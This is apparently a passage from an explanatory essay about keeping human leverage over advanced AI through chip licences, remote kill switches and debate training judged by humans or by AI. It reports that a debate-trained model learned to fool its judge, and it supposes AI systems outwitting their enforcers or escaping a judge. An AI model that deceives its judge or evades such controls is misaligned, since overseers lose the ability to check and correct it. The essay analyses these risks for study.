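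A licence like this would make AI systems need people, whatever people's skills. Suppose that AI systems could do every job people do, but four-fifths of their computing ran on licensed chips and their output was proportional to their computing. If people withheld the licences, the AI systems could produce only a fifth as much. In Mohseni's model, θ would be 0.2, and the AI systems would do better to give up as much as 80 percent of the resources than to lose the licences.

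Those resources would go to whoever issues the licences, which is why Mohseni objects to relying on control of computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to hold back its rival's military and AI. The ability to cut off the supply gave the American government power, but ordinary people in either country gained no bargaining power.

It isn't easy to share this power more widely. If any one of ten offices could issue a licence, the offices could undercut each other, as ten equally skilled repair crews would. If all ten had to agree, each would have a veto, and the people running the offices would still be a small group. A government that answered to voters might share the proceeds, but if it lived on licence fees it would need its taxpayers less, as Kuwait's government did after the country found oil.

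People who depend on a lock also have reason to remove it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over fears that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they could, and argued the next month that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. China has also spent tens of billions of dollars on making its own chips.

### Could the need outlast the reasons for it?

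A need that is deliberately built into a system can last a long time. Since the 1960s, for example, the United States has put locks on many of its nuclear warheads so that the crews holding them can't use them without a code. The locks have lasted because the government wants them and is stronger than the crews.

Jury trials are more like debate, because two skilled lawyers argue in front of people who know less law than they do, and the verdict decides the case. The American Constitution still guarantees jury trials for serious crimes and many lawsuits, but the lawyers can avoid the jury by making a deal. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that federal courts ended 11.5 percent of civil cases with a trial in 1962, and only 1.8 percent in 2002. About nine in ten federal criminal defendants now plead guilty, usually in the hope of a lighter sentence. Jurors still have some influence, since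 both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury would decide.

The owners of AI systems have one good reason to keep a judge. Kenton and Janzer's model got worse once it learned to fool its judge, which would hurt a company selling it. But the company needs accurate judgement, which doesn't have to come from a human. Kenton and Janzer's judge was an AI. GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time before hearing any debate, while Carro and colleagues' human judges reached 58 percent after one. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were also more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 percent against 70.1 percent. Human time was expected to be too expensive, so the original proposal suggested training a program to predict what human judges would say and letting it decide most debates.

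People are harder to replace when the question is what they want. A program can predict how residents would feel about a new airport, but checking the prediction requires asking some of them. An owner that cares only about its own wishes can skip that step, and debate would then serve the owner, just as a lenient garage serves the driver.

The AI system itself needs a judge for an even shorter time. Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system can answer without a debate. From then on it needs no verdict unless its owner trains it further. A defender of the design could reply that this doesn't matter if years of debate have produced a system that tells the truth, because people would be relying on its honesty and it would have no wish to escape the judge. The system would then be aligned, and the need for a judge would have lasted long enough to make it so. Nobody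 has yet shown that debate training produces such a system. Kenton and Janzer measured whether answers to mathematics problems were right, and they list reducing deception among the things still to test.

A built-in requirement for human judgement is more likely to last if rivals enforce it on each other. If the United States and China each held a key needed to run the other's largest data centres, neither could drop the requirement alone, and each would watch for cheating because it feared what the other might build. This would protect people only as long as neither the two governments nor the AI systems working for them saw more to gain from dropping the requirement together.

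Mohseni argues that people should make AI systems commit to future terms while people can still halt the move to more independent AI. If people wait, they will have to negotiate with a stronger party. But an early commitment has to bind a system that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it.
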